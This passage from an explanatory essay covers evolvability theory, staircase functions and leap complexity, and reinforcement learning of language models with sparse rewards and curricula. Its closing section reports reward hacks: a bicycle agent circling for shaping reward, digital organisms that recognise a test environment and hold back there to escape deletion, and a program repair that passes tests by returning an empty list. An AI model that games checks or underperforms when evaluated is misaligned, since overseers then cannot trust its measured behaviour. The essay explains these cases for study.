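In each generation, the population tries a limited number of mutants and estimates each one's performance from a limited number of experiences. If any mutant beats the parent by more than a set tolerance, one such mutant takes over. Otherwise, the next parent is drawn from those whose performance is within the tolerance of the parent's, so neutral and slightly harmful changes can also spread. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process reliably gets close to perfect performance from any starting point, and if the numbers of mutants, experiences and generations it needs grow only polynomially with *n*. With *n* = 100 conditions, a polynomial such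 as *n*^2 is 10,000, while the exponential 2^*n* is about 10^30.

The AND of any unknown set of conditions is evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common. Valiant's mutations add, remove or swap one condition, and he proves that a sequence of such changes leads to the right set. Parities are not evolvable under the same circumstances, however the organism represents them. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Michael Kearns, and the underlying reason is that no function can resemble many parities at once. For any function with outputs of +1 and −1, the squares of its correlations with the 2^*n* parities of *n* conditions add up to exactly 1, so at most a million parities can have a correlation as large as 0.001 with it. With 100 conditions, a population that tested a billion candidates could find a correlation that large with at most 10^15 of the 10^30 parities. If the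 ideal function were any of the others, every candidate would perform almost no better than chance.

This limit also applies beyond Valiant's rules for selection. In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that the evolvable classes are exactly those that a learner can learn from correlational statistical queries. In each query, the learner proposes a function and finds out roughly how well it correlates with the target. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) sets out the theorem, and *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) reports that several variants of the evolutionary model are equivalent to this kind of learning.

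Gradient descent is closely related. With squared error, the target affects the slope for each weight only through its correlation with the change in output that adjusting the weight would cause. A noisy version of SGD can run entirely on statistical queries, so limits on such queries apply to it too. Those limits don't apply to every network, because a programmer can design an unusual one in which gradient descent imitates some other algorithm.

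Valiant admits that parities may seem biologically unnatural, but says his theory predicts this. He thinks complex mechanisms evolve through a series of different targets. A population first evolves some simple functions, whose outputs then serve as inputs for the next layer, and this can continue indefinitely "as long as each layer is on its own beneficial". Lenski and colleagues met that condition in Avida by rewarding the simpler functions. Valiant does not show that nature meets it, and he attributes the useful targets to a lucky combination of the environment and what evolved before. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) reports that few studies have checked whether functions that are evolvable in theory do evolve in a simulation.

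### Learning a staircase

The best demonstration with neural networks compares two targets that end in the same place. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, trained a five-layer network on the product of ten bits out of 30. They then trained an identical network, with the same settings, on a sum that builds up to that product:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

A sum like this is called a staircase function. The network trained on it reached almost zero error, while the network trained on the ten-bit product alone did no better than one that ignores its inputs.

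A three-term staircase, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, shows why. Different products are uncorrelated, so each one the network hasn't learned adds 1 to the average squared error. A network that always outputs 0 has an error of 3. Learning x₁ reduces it to 2, learning x₁x₂ reduces it to 1, and learning x₁x₂x₃ reduces it to 0. If the target were x₁x₂x₃ alone, the error would stay at 1 until the network had begun to learn the whole product. The early terms also make the later ones easier to find. Once a unit represents x₁, gradient descent has to find only one more input to learn x₁x₂, instead of a pair. Abbe and colleagues measured how strongly each product was present in the network's output during training, and the products appeared in order from shortest to longest.

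The staircase network learned the ten-bit product from different feedback than the other network received, because its target also gave credit for nine easier products.

Abbe and colleagues also prove that networks can learn staircase functions in polynomial time, but the proof is for a special network trained one layer and one unit at a time. For ordinary networks trained with ordinary SGD, they rely on experiments.

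### How much does a missing step cost?

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) extended the idea to staircases with missing steps. They define a number called the leap. They write the target as a sum of products, put the products in order, and count how many inputs in each product have not appeared in an earlier one. The leap is the largest of these counts, using the order that makes the largest count as small as possible.

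| Target | New inputs in each term | Leap |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 4 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |

For a target with leap *k* among *d* inputs, they conjecture that SGD needs about

*d*^max(*k*−1, 1)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 inputs, a leap of 1 takes about 100 steps and a leap of 4 takes about 1,000,000. A leap of 2 also takes about 100, so by this formula a staircase can lose a single step almost for free. Losing two steps in a row multiplies the training time by 100, and losing three in a row multiplies it by 10,000.

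One well-placed intermediate goal can greatly reduce the training needed. The product of eight bits has a leap of 8, and learning it with 100 inputs would take about 10^14 training steps. If the target also includes the product of the first four bits, the largest leap falls to 4 and the number of training steps to about a million. As with the variations in Murphy's calculation, the training steps for each leap add instead of multiplying, so the total is close to the number needed for the largest leap.

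The function in the last row of the table has seven terms, and six of them are only one input away from the term before. It is still as hard to learn as the four-bit product alone, because no simpler term leads to the first one. Abbe and colleagues had already conjectured in 2021 that ordinary networks cannot efficiently learn long staircases whose lower steps are missing. Rewarding many steps near the goal therefore doesn't make up for a gap at the beginning.

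The leap formula depends on several assumptions. The inputs must be independent random bits or independent numbers drawn from a bell curve. The target may depend on only a fixed number of inputs, however large *d* becomes. The network is fully connected, starts from random weights with no preferred direction, and sees a new example at every step. Even then, the conjecture excludes some rare, specially balanced choices of coefficients. Inputs in real data are seldom independent, and a correlation between two of them could supply an early signal that the formula doesn't account for.

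Abbe and colleagues have proved only part of the conjecture. Their proof covers a certain class of functions with bell-curve inputs, and two-layer networks trained one layer at a time with a modified form of SGD. They also prove that learners limited to correlational queries need time that grows exponentially with the leap, which agrees with the formula. The evidence for ordinary SGD on random bits is experimental. In one run with 100 inputs, the target was a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The error fell in stages, with a long flat stretch before each large leap.

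### Steps that combine earlier steps

A simple staircase adds one input at a time, so it would need a thousand steps to reach a product of a thousand bits. Avida's organisms had a faster way to build, since a single nand can join two results that each took several operations. Recent work gives networks a similar ability. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study *hierarchical* staircase functions, in which each new product combines a small number of earlier ones. With eight inputs, an example has three levels:

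- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

The target is a weighted sum of all three. The products double in length at each level, so ten levels are enough for a product of 1,024 bits. The leap is only 2, but the 2023 results don't cover this case because the number of relevant inputs grows with *d*.

Ren and colleagues prove that a network with enough layers can learn these functions using resources polynomial in the number of inputs, layers and terms. Each layer forms every product of up to a fixed number of the features it receives, and training then keeps the products in the target and sets the rest to zero. This pruning is essential because there are 2^1,024 possible products of 1,024 bits, far too many to check. If only a few hundred remain at one level, there are only tens of thousands of pairs to try at the next. But training also prunes any product missing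 from the target, even if it would have been a useful part of something larger.

They also prove that some of these functions are out of reach for networks with a fixed number of layers, provided the units are smooth and the weights are not too large. So the learner needs enough layers to build on its intermediate results, as well as rewards for them. However, Ren and colleagues built the multiplication into their network and trained it layer by layer. They leave open whether a standard network, with all its layers learning together, would find the same hierarchy.

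### Progress that the error does not show

Barak and colleagues show that a network can be learning a short parity even while its error curve is flat. They trained many kinds of network on products of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable step size, every kind succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The networks usually did hardly better than guessing for most of that time, and then their error dropped rapidly.

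Several observations count against explaining this as a blind search that eventually got lucky, although it looks like one. A blind search is as likely to succeed on its first guess as on any later one, yet Barak and colleagues saw no very early successes in a million runs. The time to success depended heavily on the network's initial weights and much less on which examples it saw. Making the network wider stopped helping beyond a certain point, whereas running more blind searches in parallel would keep shortening the time to success.

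The slopes explain what was happening. Take one unit that adds up five inputs with equal weights of 1 and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Let the target be x₁x₂, and let the error be minus the average of output times target. Working through all 32 possible inputs gives the first step of gradient descent:

| Weight on | Change after one step |
|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | +3/16 × η |
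| x₃, x₄ and x₅ | −1/16 × η |

The weights on the two relevant inputs rise and the others fall, even though neither x₁ nor x₂ is correlated with the target. This happens because the unit responds to all five inputs together, and its response includes small contributions from many of their products. Repeated steps amplify the difference between the weights until the output visibly depends on the right inputs. Barak and colleagues found that the weights moved steadily away from their starting values while the error curve was flat.

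The traces get fainter as the problem grows. For a product of *k* bits among *n* inputs, the difference between relevant and irrelevant weights is roughly *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2), and detecting it takes about *n*^(*k*−1) examples. With 100 inputs and four bits, the difference is about one part in a thousand and takes about a million examples to detect. The leap formula also gives a million steps for this problem.

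Hidden progress therefore makes short parities learnable, but not long ones. This is consistent with Valiant's result, which covers parities of every length, and with the 2021 network's failure on ten bits out of 30. Barak and colleagues also found that training time grew faster on larger problems than on small ones. Their theorem for an ordinary two-layer network requires special starting weights and very large batches of examples, although in the experiments even batches of one example often worked.

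### How far does this apply to Avida?

The networks and the digital organisms have the same difficulty. EQU is a two-bit parity, so a score based on similarity to EQU gives no credit for copying either input. In both settings, experimenters made a hard function reachable by adding credit for easier ones. The theory also suggests why EQU could still evolve when one or two simpler functions went unrewarded, but never did when all eight did. A population may be able to cross a narrow gap between rewarded functions but not a wide one. If so, removing the rewards for the four easiest functions could hinder the evolution of EQU more than removing the rewards for four scattered ones. This prediction is speculative, and the few combinations researchers have tried in Avida don't test it.

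The formulas themselves don't apply to Avida. A network learning a parity has to find a few relevant inputs among many, whereas an Avida organism has to assemble a program that combines EQU's only two inputs, both of which are relevant. Nothing in Avida corresponds exactly to *d* or *k*, so we can't use a leap to predict how many generations EQU will take to evolve.

Avida's rewards are also stricter than the feedback in these models. In Valiant's model, an organism that computed AND would have a performance of 1/2 on EQU, because AND gives the right answer for three of the four input combinations. In Avida, the same organism would get no credit toward EQU.

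Hidden progress of the kind Barak and colleagues found can't happen in Avida, because Avida has no gradients to amplify a faint trace of the right answer. The information needed for EQU did build up gradually in Avida, but this depended largely on rewards for other functions. A network learning a parity also receives the correct output for every example, while an Avida organism gains computing time only when it succeeds. Reinforcement learning that rewards a language model only for complete success is closer to Avida in this respect.

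## Can training give a language model a skill it starts without?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. They often then train it further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums with known answers or programs that have to pass tests.

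The reward in this second stage is usually 1 for a completely correct answer and 0 for anything else. A language model trained this way can get stuck, like the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU.

### When every answer in a group fails

A popular training method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem and compares them with one another. If answer *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

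*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / (σ + ε)

where *r̄* is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of answers with negative ones. The table shows the advantages for a group of 16 with a binary reward, ignoring ε.

| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
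|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

If only one of the 16 answers is correct, training strongly reinforces it. But if all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problem then contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. This is most likely to happen with the hardest problems, from which the model could learn the most.

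How often this happens depends on the model's success rate, *p*. Suppose each training step uses 48 problems with 16 answers each, or 768 answers. The chance that at least one of them is correct is

1 − (1 − *p*)^768

If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, about 54 percent of training steps will include a correct answer to reinforce. If it succeeds once in a million, only 0.08 percent will, or about one step in 1,300. A run of 1,000 steps would then have only a 54 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer.

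A model in this position is worse off than an Avida population in one respect. Neutral and slightly harmful mutations keep changing a population's genomes even when none earns a reward, and later mutations can build on those changes. But when every answer in every group fails, GRPO leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next step draws answers from the same probabilities.

### Easier graphs

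Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task on which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never earned a reward. Each problem lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, in which several branches lead out from a central node. The model has to write out the path from the centre to a given node at the tip of one branch. The hard version has ten branches, each of length ten.

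Picking a branch at random and following it perfectly would succeed one time in ten, so the model must have had trouble with more than choosing the branch. If a model picks the branch at random and gets each of the eight later connections right half the time, its chance of success is 0.1 × 0.5^8, or about 1 in 2,600. With five branches of length five, there are only three later connections, and the chance is 0.2 × 0.5^3, or 1 in 40. These rates are invented, but they show how a smaller version of a task can produce successes for training to reinforce.

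Prakash and Buvanesh first tried four methods on the hard graphs alone. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. VinePPO and Rewarding Progress are meant to credit individual steps in an answer. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning encourages variety by aiming for at least one success among several attempts. All four methods stayed at zero on the hard graphs. They did learn a small version with three branches of length three, which the untrained model already solved about 20 percent of the time.

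The failure of the two methods that credit individual steps is the most instructive, because they are supposed to provide dense rewards, meaning feedback throughout an answer instead of only at the end. VinePPO stops an answer partway and has the model finish it several times. The fraction of these continuations that succeed is the value of the partial answer, and the reward for a step is the change in value:

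reward for a step = value after the step − value before it

If no continuation ever succeeds, every step earns 0 − 0 = 0. The feedback is more frequent, but it all depends on final success, so it provides no information until the model succeeds at least once. The equivalent in Avida would be to replace the reward for NAND with a reward for how often a program's immediate offspring performed EQU.

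Rewarding Progress can avoid zero rewards by having a different model, the prover, finish the answers. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that could solve about 65 and 85 percent of the hard graphs. About half or more of the steps then had a non-zero reward, but the model in training still failed, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. They suspect that the provers were too unlike the model, since a step that helps a capable prover finish may be useless to a model that cannot continue from it. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the general point that an intermediate step has to be useful to the learner that takes it.

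Changing the training problems worked, without any change to the training method. When half the graphs were smaller ones, with five branches of length five, Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard graphs as well. One model trained on this mixture reached about 85 percent on the hard graphs. Perhaps more surprisingly, another model reached 65 percent on them after training only on the smaller graphs. Most of the skill needed for the hard task could therefore come from rewards for the easier one.

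Two other kinds of easy graph did not help. With two branches of length five, the model learned to examine two branches and then answer, which usually fails when there are ten. With five branches of length two, the destination is next to the centre, so the model learned to look it up in the list and showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs. Both times, the average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. An easy problem helps only if the method that solves it is also part of solving the hard one.

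Mixing all four kinds of graph in equal shares also worked, and Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available difficulty when nobody knows which one will help. The advice is sensible, but their mixture included the five-by-five graphs that had already worked. The result therefore shows that the unhelpful graphs did no serious harm, but not whether a model could learn to follow a long branch from one kind of graph, learn to choose among many branches from another, and combine the two.

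### Partial credit, then none

Another way to provide intermediate steps is to reward partial success on the hard task itself. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which the player designs a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for describing the factories and wrote new families of puzzles, so that no model could have seen the solutions in its training text. In the family they studied most closely, the factory had to accept every tape containing a particular sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

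The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of these puzzles in 128 sampled attempts at each (pass@128). Each training step used 48 problems and 16 answers, as in the earlier calculation. The model earned a reward only if its factory passed every test, and it made no progress under this binary reward.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of tests that a factory passed. This partial-credit reward rose for about 100 training steps and then levelled off, and fewer than 0.01 percent of answers passed every test. A likely reason is that a factory can pass many tests without detecting the sequence. For instance, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test in which the robot's tape lacks the sequence.

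The researchers then switched this partly trained model back to the binary reward. Its success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 training steps, then rose abruptly, and by the end of training the model solved essentially all of the test puzzles. They call this grokking, a term for a neural network's sudden improvement after a long period with little change in performance.

The model probably produced a few correct answers during the flat stretch of 450 steps. With 768 answers per step, a success rate of 0.01 percent would give about 35 correct answers over that stretch, while a rate of one in a million would probably give none. The warm-up may have mattered mainly because it raised the success rate from a level where binary reward almost never provides a training signal to one where it occasionally does. A single success in a group of 16 then gets the advantage of 3.87 shown earlier.

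The advantage formula also suggests why removing partial credit helped. Suppose that in one group, one factory passes every test, seven pass 90 percent, and eight pass half.

| Factory passes | Number in group | Advantage with partial credit | Advantage with binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 1 | 1.42 | 3.87 |
| 90 percent of tests | 7 | 0.93 | −0.26 |
| Half the tests | 8 | −0.99 | −0.26 |

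With partial credit, training reinforces each of the seven near misses almost as strongly as the one correct factory. If the near misses depend on a shortcut that can't be extended to a full solution, the model learns the shortcut. The binary reward reinforces only the correct factory, but the model can't learn from it until it produces one.

This recipe failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where partial credit rose modestly and then stalled, and no answer passed every test. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with training on related puzzles. Training on puzzles about matching patterns led to near-complete success on the original family, but training on puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits did not, although the two kinds were about equally difficult. As with the graphs, an easier task has to share a method with the harder one to help.

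The same long plateau and sudden rise appeared with a different model, Nemotron-14B, and with programs that simulate bouncing balls. But the listed settings include only one random seed, so it is unclear how much the length of the plateau would vary between repeated runs.

### How the two designs compare with Avida

Both experiments have the same outline as the EQU-only runs and their counterpart with all the rewards.

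| Experiment | Result when only the hard task earned a reward | Intermediate reward | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQU in Avida | 0 of 50 populations | Eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 populations |
| Ten-by-ten graphs | Zero success | Five-by-five graphs | About 85 percent solved in one model |
| Manufactoria puzzles | No progress | Share of tests passed, then withdrawn | Nearly 100 percent solved |

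The graph experiment is closer to Avida, because a five-by-five graph, like NAND, is a complete task that is rewarded in full or not at all. An important difference is that a small graph is a small version of a large one, whereas NAND is a component of EQU.

Sun and colleagues rewarded partial matches to the goal, which Lenski and colleagues had deliberately avoided. Partial credit failed as a complete method but worked as a warm-up, and they could then withdraw it without losing the progress it had produced. In Avida, mutations gradually destroy an unrewarded function, but a language model's weights change only when training changes them. A half-learned skill can therefore last through a long period with little reward, provided that updates from other problems don't overwrite it.

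### Proofs that easy examples are needed

Two theoretical papers from 2026 explain why the range of difficulty matters. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues analyse a task with two separate chains of *n* nodes. Given a starting node, a simplified transformer (the type of network behind most language models) has to find the end of the chain that contains it. It can output any number of nodes on the way, but only the final answer earns a reward.

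If enough of the training problems start close to the end of a chain, the network provably learns to follow the chain one node at a time. Training time grows no faster than about *n*^2, and the learned method also works from starting points much farther away. If every problem starts far from the end, at a distance that grows in proportion to *n*, the network's behaviour hardly changes even after a training time that grows exponentially with *n*.

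Even a network that wanders at random is rewarded about half the time, because there are only two possible answers. But when it starts far from the end of a chain, the rewards contain almost no information about which steps were good. Suppose the network has a slight tendency to step forwards. Near the end of a chain, strengthening that tendency makes the network noticeably more likely to reach the right end. From far away, it will almost certainly jump to an unrelated node before it arrives, so its answer will be right about half the time even if it steps forwards slightly more often. A learner with a partly correct guess at a parity has the same problem.

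Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the idea on an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using systems of arithmetic equations. They sorted the problems into levels by how much reasoning each required and measured accuracy at level 15.

| Training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained without any level-15 problems did far better on them than the model trained on nothing else. Easy problems still helped when Ran-Milo and colleagues held the number of difficulty levels constant, so the greater variety of the mixed sets doesn't fully explain the gain. Training only on very simple problems also failed. The theorem is about a much simpler network and one artificial task, so it does not prove that every hard skill needs easy examples. But the experiment is good evidence that the result isn't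 peculiar to that network.

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) ask how far apart the levels of difficulty can be. Their network can already perform each individual step of a task and has to learn to perform *L* steps in a row. They prove that a binary reward on the final answer can teach short sequences. Beyond a critical length, an untrained network gets almost no useful signal, and that signal shrinks exponentially as *L* grows.

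Training on a mix of lengths overcomes this. If each length is a moderate multiple of the one before, the network starts improving at the next length while it is still improving at the current one. If the multiple is large, the network masters one length, makes no visible progress for a long time, and then learns the next length quickly. This resembles a staircase function with missing steps, except that here each step can be larger than the one before. Eight doublings take the length from 4 steps to 1,024.

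In experiments on multiplying long numbers, Huang and colleagues found that the model improved steadily when the training set included a smooth range of lengths. With only a few widely spaced lengths, the model received no reward on the longer ones for long periods, and sometimes never improved. They compare these plateaus with the one Sun and colleagues found. The comparison is reasonable but loose, because the final stage of Sun's training used a single family of puzzles, without a planned range of lengths.

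### Does reinforcement learning create skills or sharpen them?

A model that solves more problems after training may only have become more likely to do something it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this effect explains most of what reinforcement learning had achieved in language models by then.

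Their evidence comes from comparing pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10 percent of attempts. Its pass@1 is 10 percent, but with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90 percent and lowers it on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 percent, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100 percent to 50 percent because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

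Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images, using models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network). The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had many. On one set of mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell steadily.

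Given hundreds of attempts, a model might guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working for some of the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had solved 25 hard questions, and for 24 of them at least one of its answers had sound reasoning. Lucky guessing is also very unlikely to explain the results in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

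The main evidence for the opposite view in 2025 was ProRL, in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to Sun and colleagues, this training extended what a model could solve on tasks where the original did poorly, such as puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions. They add that such evidence often comes from large, varied sets of problems, which make it hard to tell what produced the improvement. These sets might well contain the kind of easier problems that researchers had to add deliberately in the graph experiment.

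Part of the disagreement is about what counts as already having a skill. A language model normally gives every possible token some probability, however small, so every correct answer is in some sense available from the start. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to a realistic number of attempts. Without such a limit, the claim would be empty, because the same reasoning could show that natural selection creates nothing, since every genome it produces was already a possible sequence.

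Failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill unless the model has had many attempts. If the Manufactoria model failed 128 times on each of the 100 test puzzles, those 12,800 failures would still be compatible, at the 95 percent level, with an average success rate as high as 1 in 4,300. At that rate, about one training step in six would contain a correct answer. Training directly on the binary reward made no progress, which is stronger evidence that the model started with almost no ability.

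The results of Yue and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues are compatible because they used different kinds of problems. Yue and colleagues tested mostly problems that the original model could solve with enough attempts, so ordinary training had plenty of successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues chose problems with no observed successes and added a reward that led towards them. In 2026, Cai and colleagues found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points.

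Cai and colleagues also tried a method that raised pass@256 by 9.8 points above the original models. They sorted problems by how many attempts the current model needed and trained it on those near the limit of its ability. They repeated this three times. However, in each round they also gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 hard problems. Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions, known as distillation, can extend what a model can solve. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about what rewards can do alone, although 20 examples a round is very little teaching.

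Researchers can also test whether a model has learned a skill by seeing if it can use the skill in new situations. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of balls bouncing in moving containers, with one complication per problem, such as gravity or a moving box. It then solved 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined two complications, almost none of which it could solve before. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as recognising starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly. So the model learned more than memorised answers, but mostly it learned to combine things it had practised.

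I would therefore side with neither slogan.

### What pretraining supplies

A language model begins reinforcement learning with far more abilities to build on than Avida's ancestor had. If a network chose at random among 100,000 possible tokens, its chance of writing one particular answer of 100 tokens would be 1 in 10^500, so it would almost certainly never earn a reward for a correct answer. Pretraining removes most of this difficulty. Human text contains worked sums, computer programs, instructions, and arguments in which the writer notices a mistake and corrects it. A network predicts such text better if it can carry out some of these procedures, so training to reduce prediction error tends to produce that ability.

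These abilities developed because they helped the model predict text, not because it was rewarded for solving problems. Reinforcement learning later puts them to that use. This is a form of co-option, much like the history of the *gltA* mutation in Lenski's citrate-using bacteria.

The models in these experiments already had relevant abilities or knowledge before the training. Yue and colleagues drew 2,048 answers to each of the hardest questions in a mathematics competition from a model that had had no reinforcement learning, and found correct solutions that included long reasoning and checks of earlier steps. Prakash and Buvanesh's small model solved a fifth of the three-by-three graphs before any training on them. The Manufactoria puzzles use an invented programming language that was new to the model, but they came with an explanation in English and an example program, and the model had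 already been trained on a great deal of code and many sets of instructions.

The proofs also assume this head start. Huang and colleagues assume that the network can already perform each single step, and Ran-Milo and colleagues assume that it slightly prefers moving forwards along the chain. Their theorems describe how rewards can extend or combine abilities that a network already has in some form, but not how pretraining produces those abilities.

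Pretraining can therefore make a binary reward sufficient for a task that would otherwise need many rewarded intermediate steps, because the model may already succeed occasionally. How often it succeeds depends on what the pretraining text contained, and a developer can estimate this before training with rewards by sampling many answers and counting the successes. But on the harder Manufactoria family, the model found no complete solution even with both pretraining and partial credit.

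## When does training build up exploits?

Rewards for partial success can help a learner reach a hard goal, but they can also teach it to collect the partial rewards and go no further. An exploit, or reward hack, is behaviour that earns reward without doing what the designer meant to reward. Exploits may also build on one another, since a small one could earn reward and supply parts for a larger one, as NAND did for EQU.

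### Riding in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. An untrained program that steers at random almost never reaches the goal, so they added small rewards for progress, a technique known as shaping. One version rewarded the program for getting closer to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

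Suppose the goal is 100 metres away and each metre gained earns one point. The table follows one lap of a small circle.

| Distance to the goal | Points for progress only | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m to 98 m | 2 | +2 |
| 98 m to 100 m | 0 | −2 |
| 100 m to 102 m | 0 | −2 |
| 102 m to 100 m | 2 | +2 |
| Whole lap | 4 | 0 |

A straight ride to the goal earns 100 points for progress. Twenty-six laps earn 104, and the program can keep circling.

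The last column shows the remedy that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out. The designer gives every state a number, Φ, called its potential, and the learner receives a bonus for each move:

bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Here γ is the discount factor, the number by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. In the table γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal, so a metre lost costs exactly what a metre gained earns. The same holds for any potential and any loop. Going from A to B to C and back to A earns

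[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

The bonuses give the learner no reason to prefer standing still over riding to the goal, even when γ is below 1 and standing still earns a bonus at every step. With γ at 0.99, a bicycle that stands still 100 metres from the goal collects 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 per step. Later bonuses count for less, so over unlimited time they add up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The bonuses on a ride from there to the goal also add up to 100 after discounting, however long the ride takes. Only the original reward for arriving makes one choice better than the other.

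Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this form never change which behaviour is best. They also proved that a designer who adds any other kind of bonus without knowing more about the task risks making an inferior behaviour earn the most reward. They showed that the potential can be built from subgoals instead of a distance, which is closer to rewarding complete functions on the way to EQU.

The guarantee has two limits. It applies to the best possible behaviour, which a learner may never find. It also preserves any fault in the original reward. If a program can move the goal instead of travelling to it and still earn the reward for arriving, potential-based bonuses will leave that exploit just as rewarding as before.

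VinePPO is one of the methods that failed on the star-shaped graphs. Its step rewards are potential differences of this kind with γ = 1, so a model can't accumulate reward by looping through the same states.

Avida blocks repeated collection more crudely, by rewarding each function only once in an organism's lifetime. If NAND doubled merit every time, an organism that performed it six times would multiply its merit by 64, twice the reward for EQU. The limit prevents this, but the rewards for simple functions still change which behaviour is best, because an organism keeps the merit it earns from them and its offspring earn it again.

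### Exploits in digital evolution

Ofria's digital organisms evolved to exploit a different kind of loophole, in an experiment he describes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. He wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without the complication of mutations that made them reproduce faster. So he tried to block those mutations. Whenever any mutation occurred, the software paused, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent.

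Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received the inputs that the test environment always supplied. Mutants that did this survived because they scored zero in the test, and they reproduced quickly outside it.

Ofria then used the same random mixture of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. Reproduction rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has an even chance of looking no faster than its parent. Only new mutants were tested, so a faster genotype could spread after one lucky result. He finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

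The anecdote gives no line of descent, so we can't tell how many steps the first exploit took or whether each one helped. Most exploits in the collection look much simpler. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and rewarded them for their average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would walk, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Another project used a program called GenProg to repair a faulty sorting program. Each candidate repair was scored by the number of tests it passed, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order.

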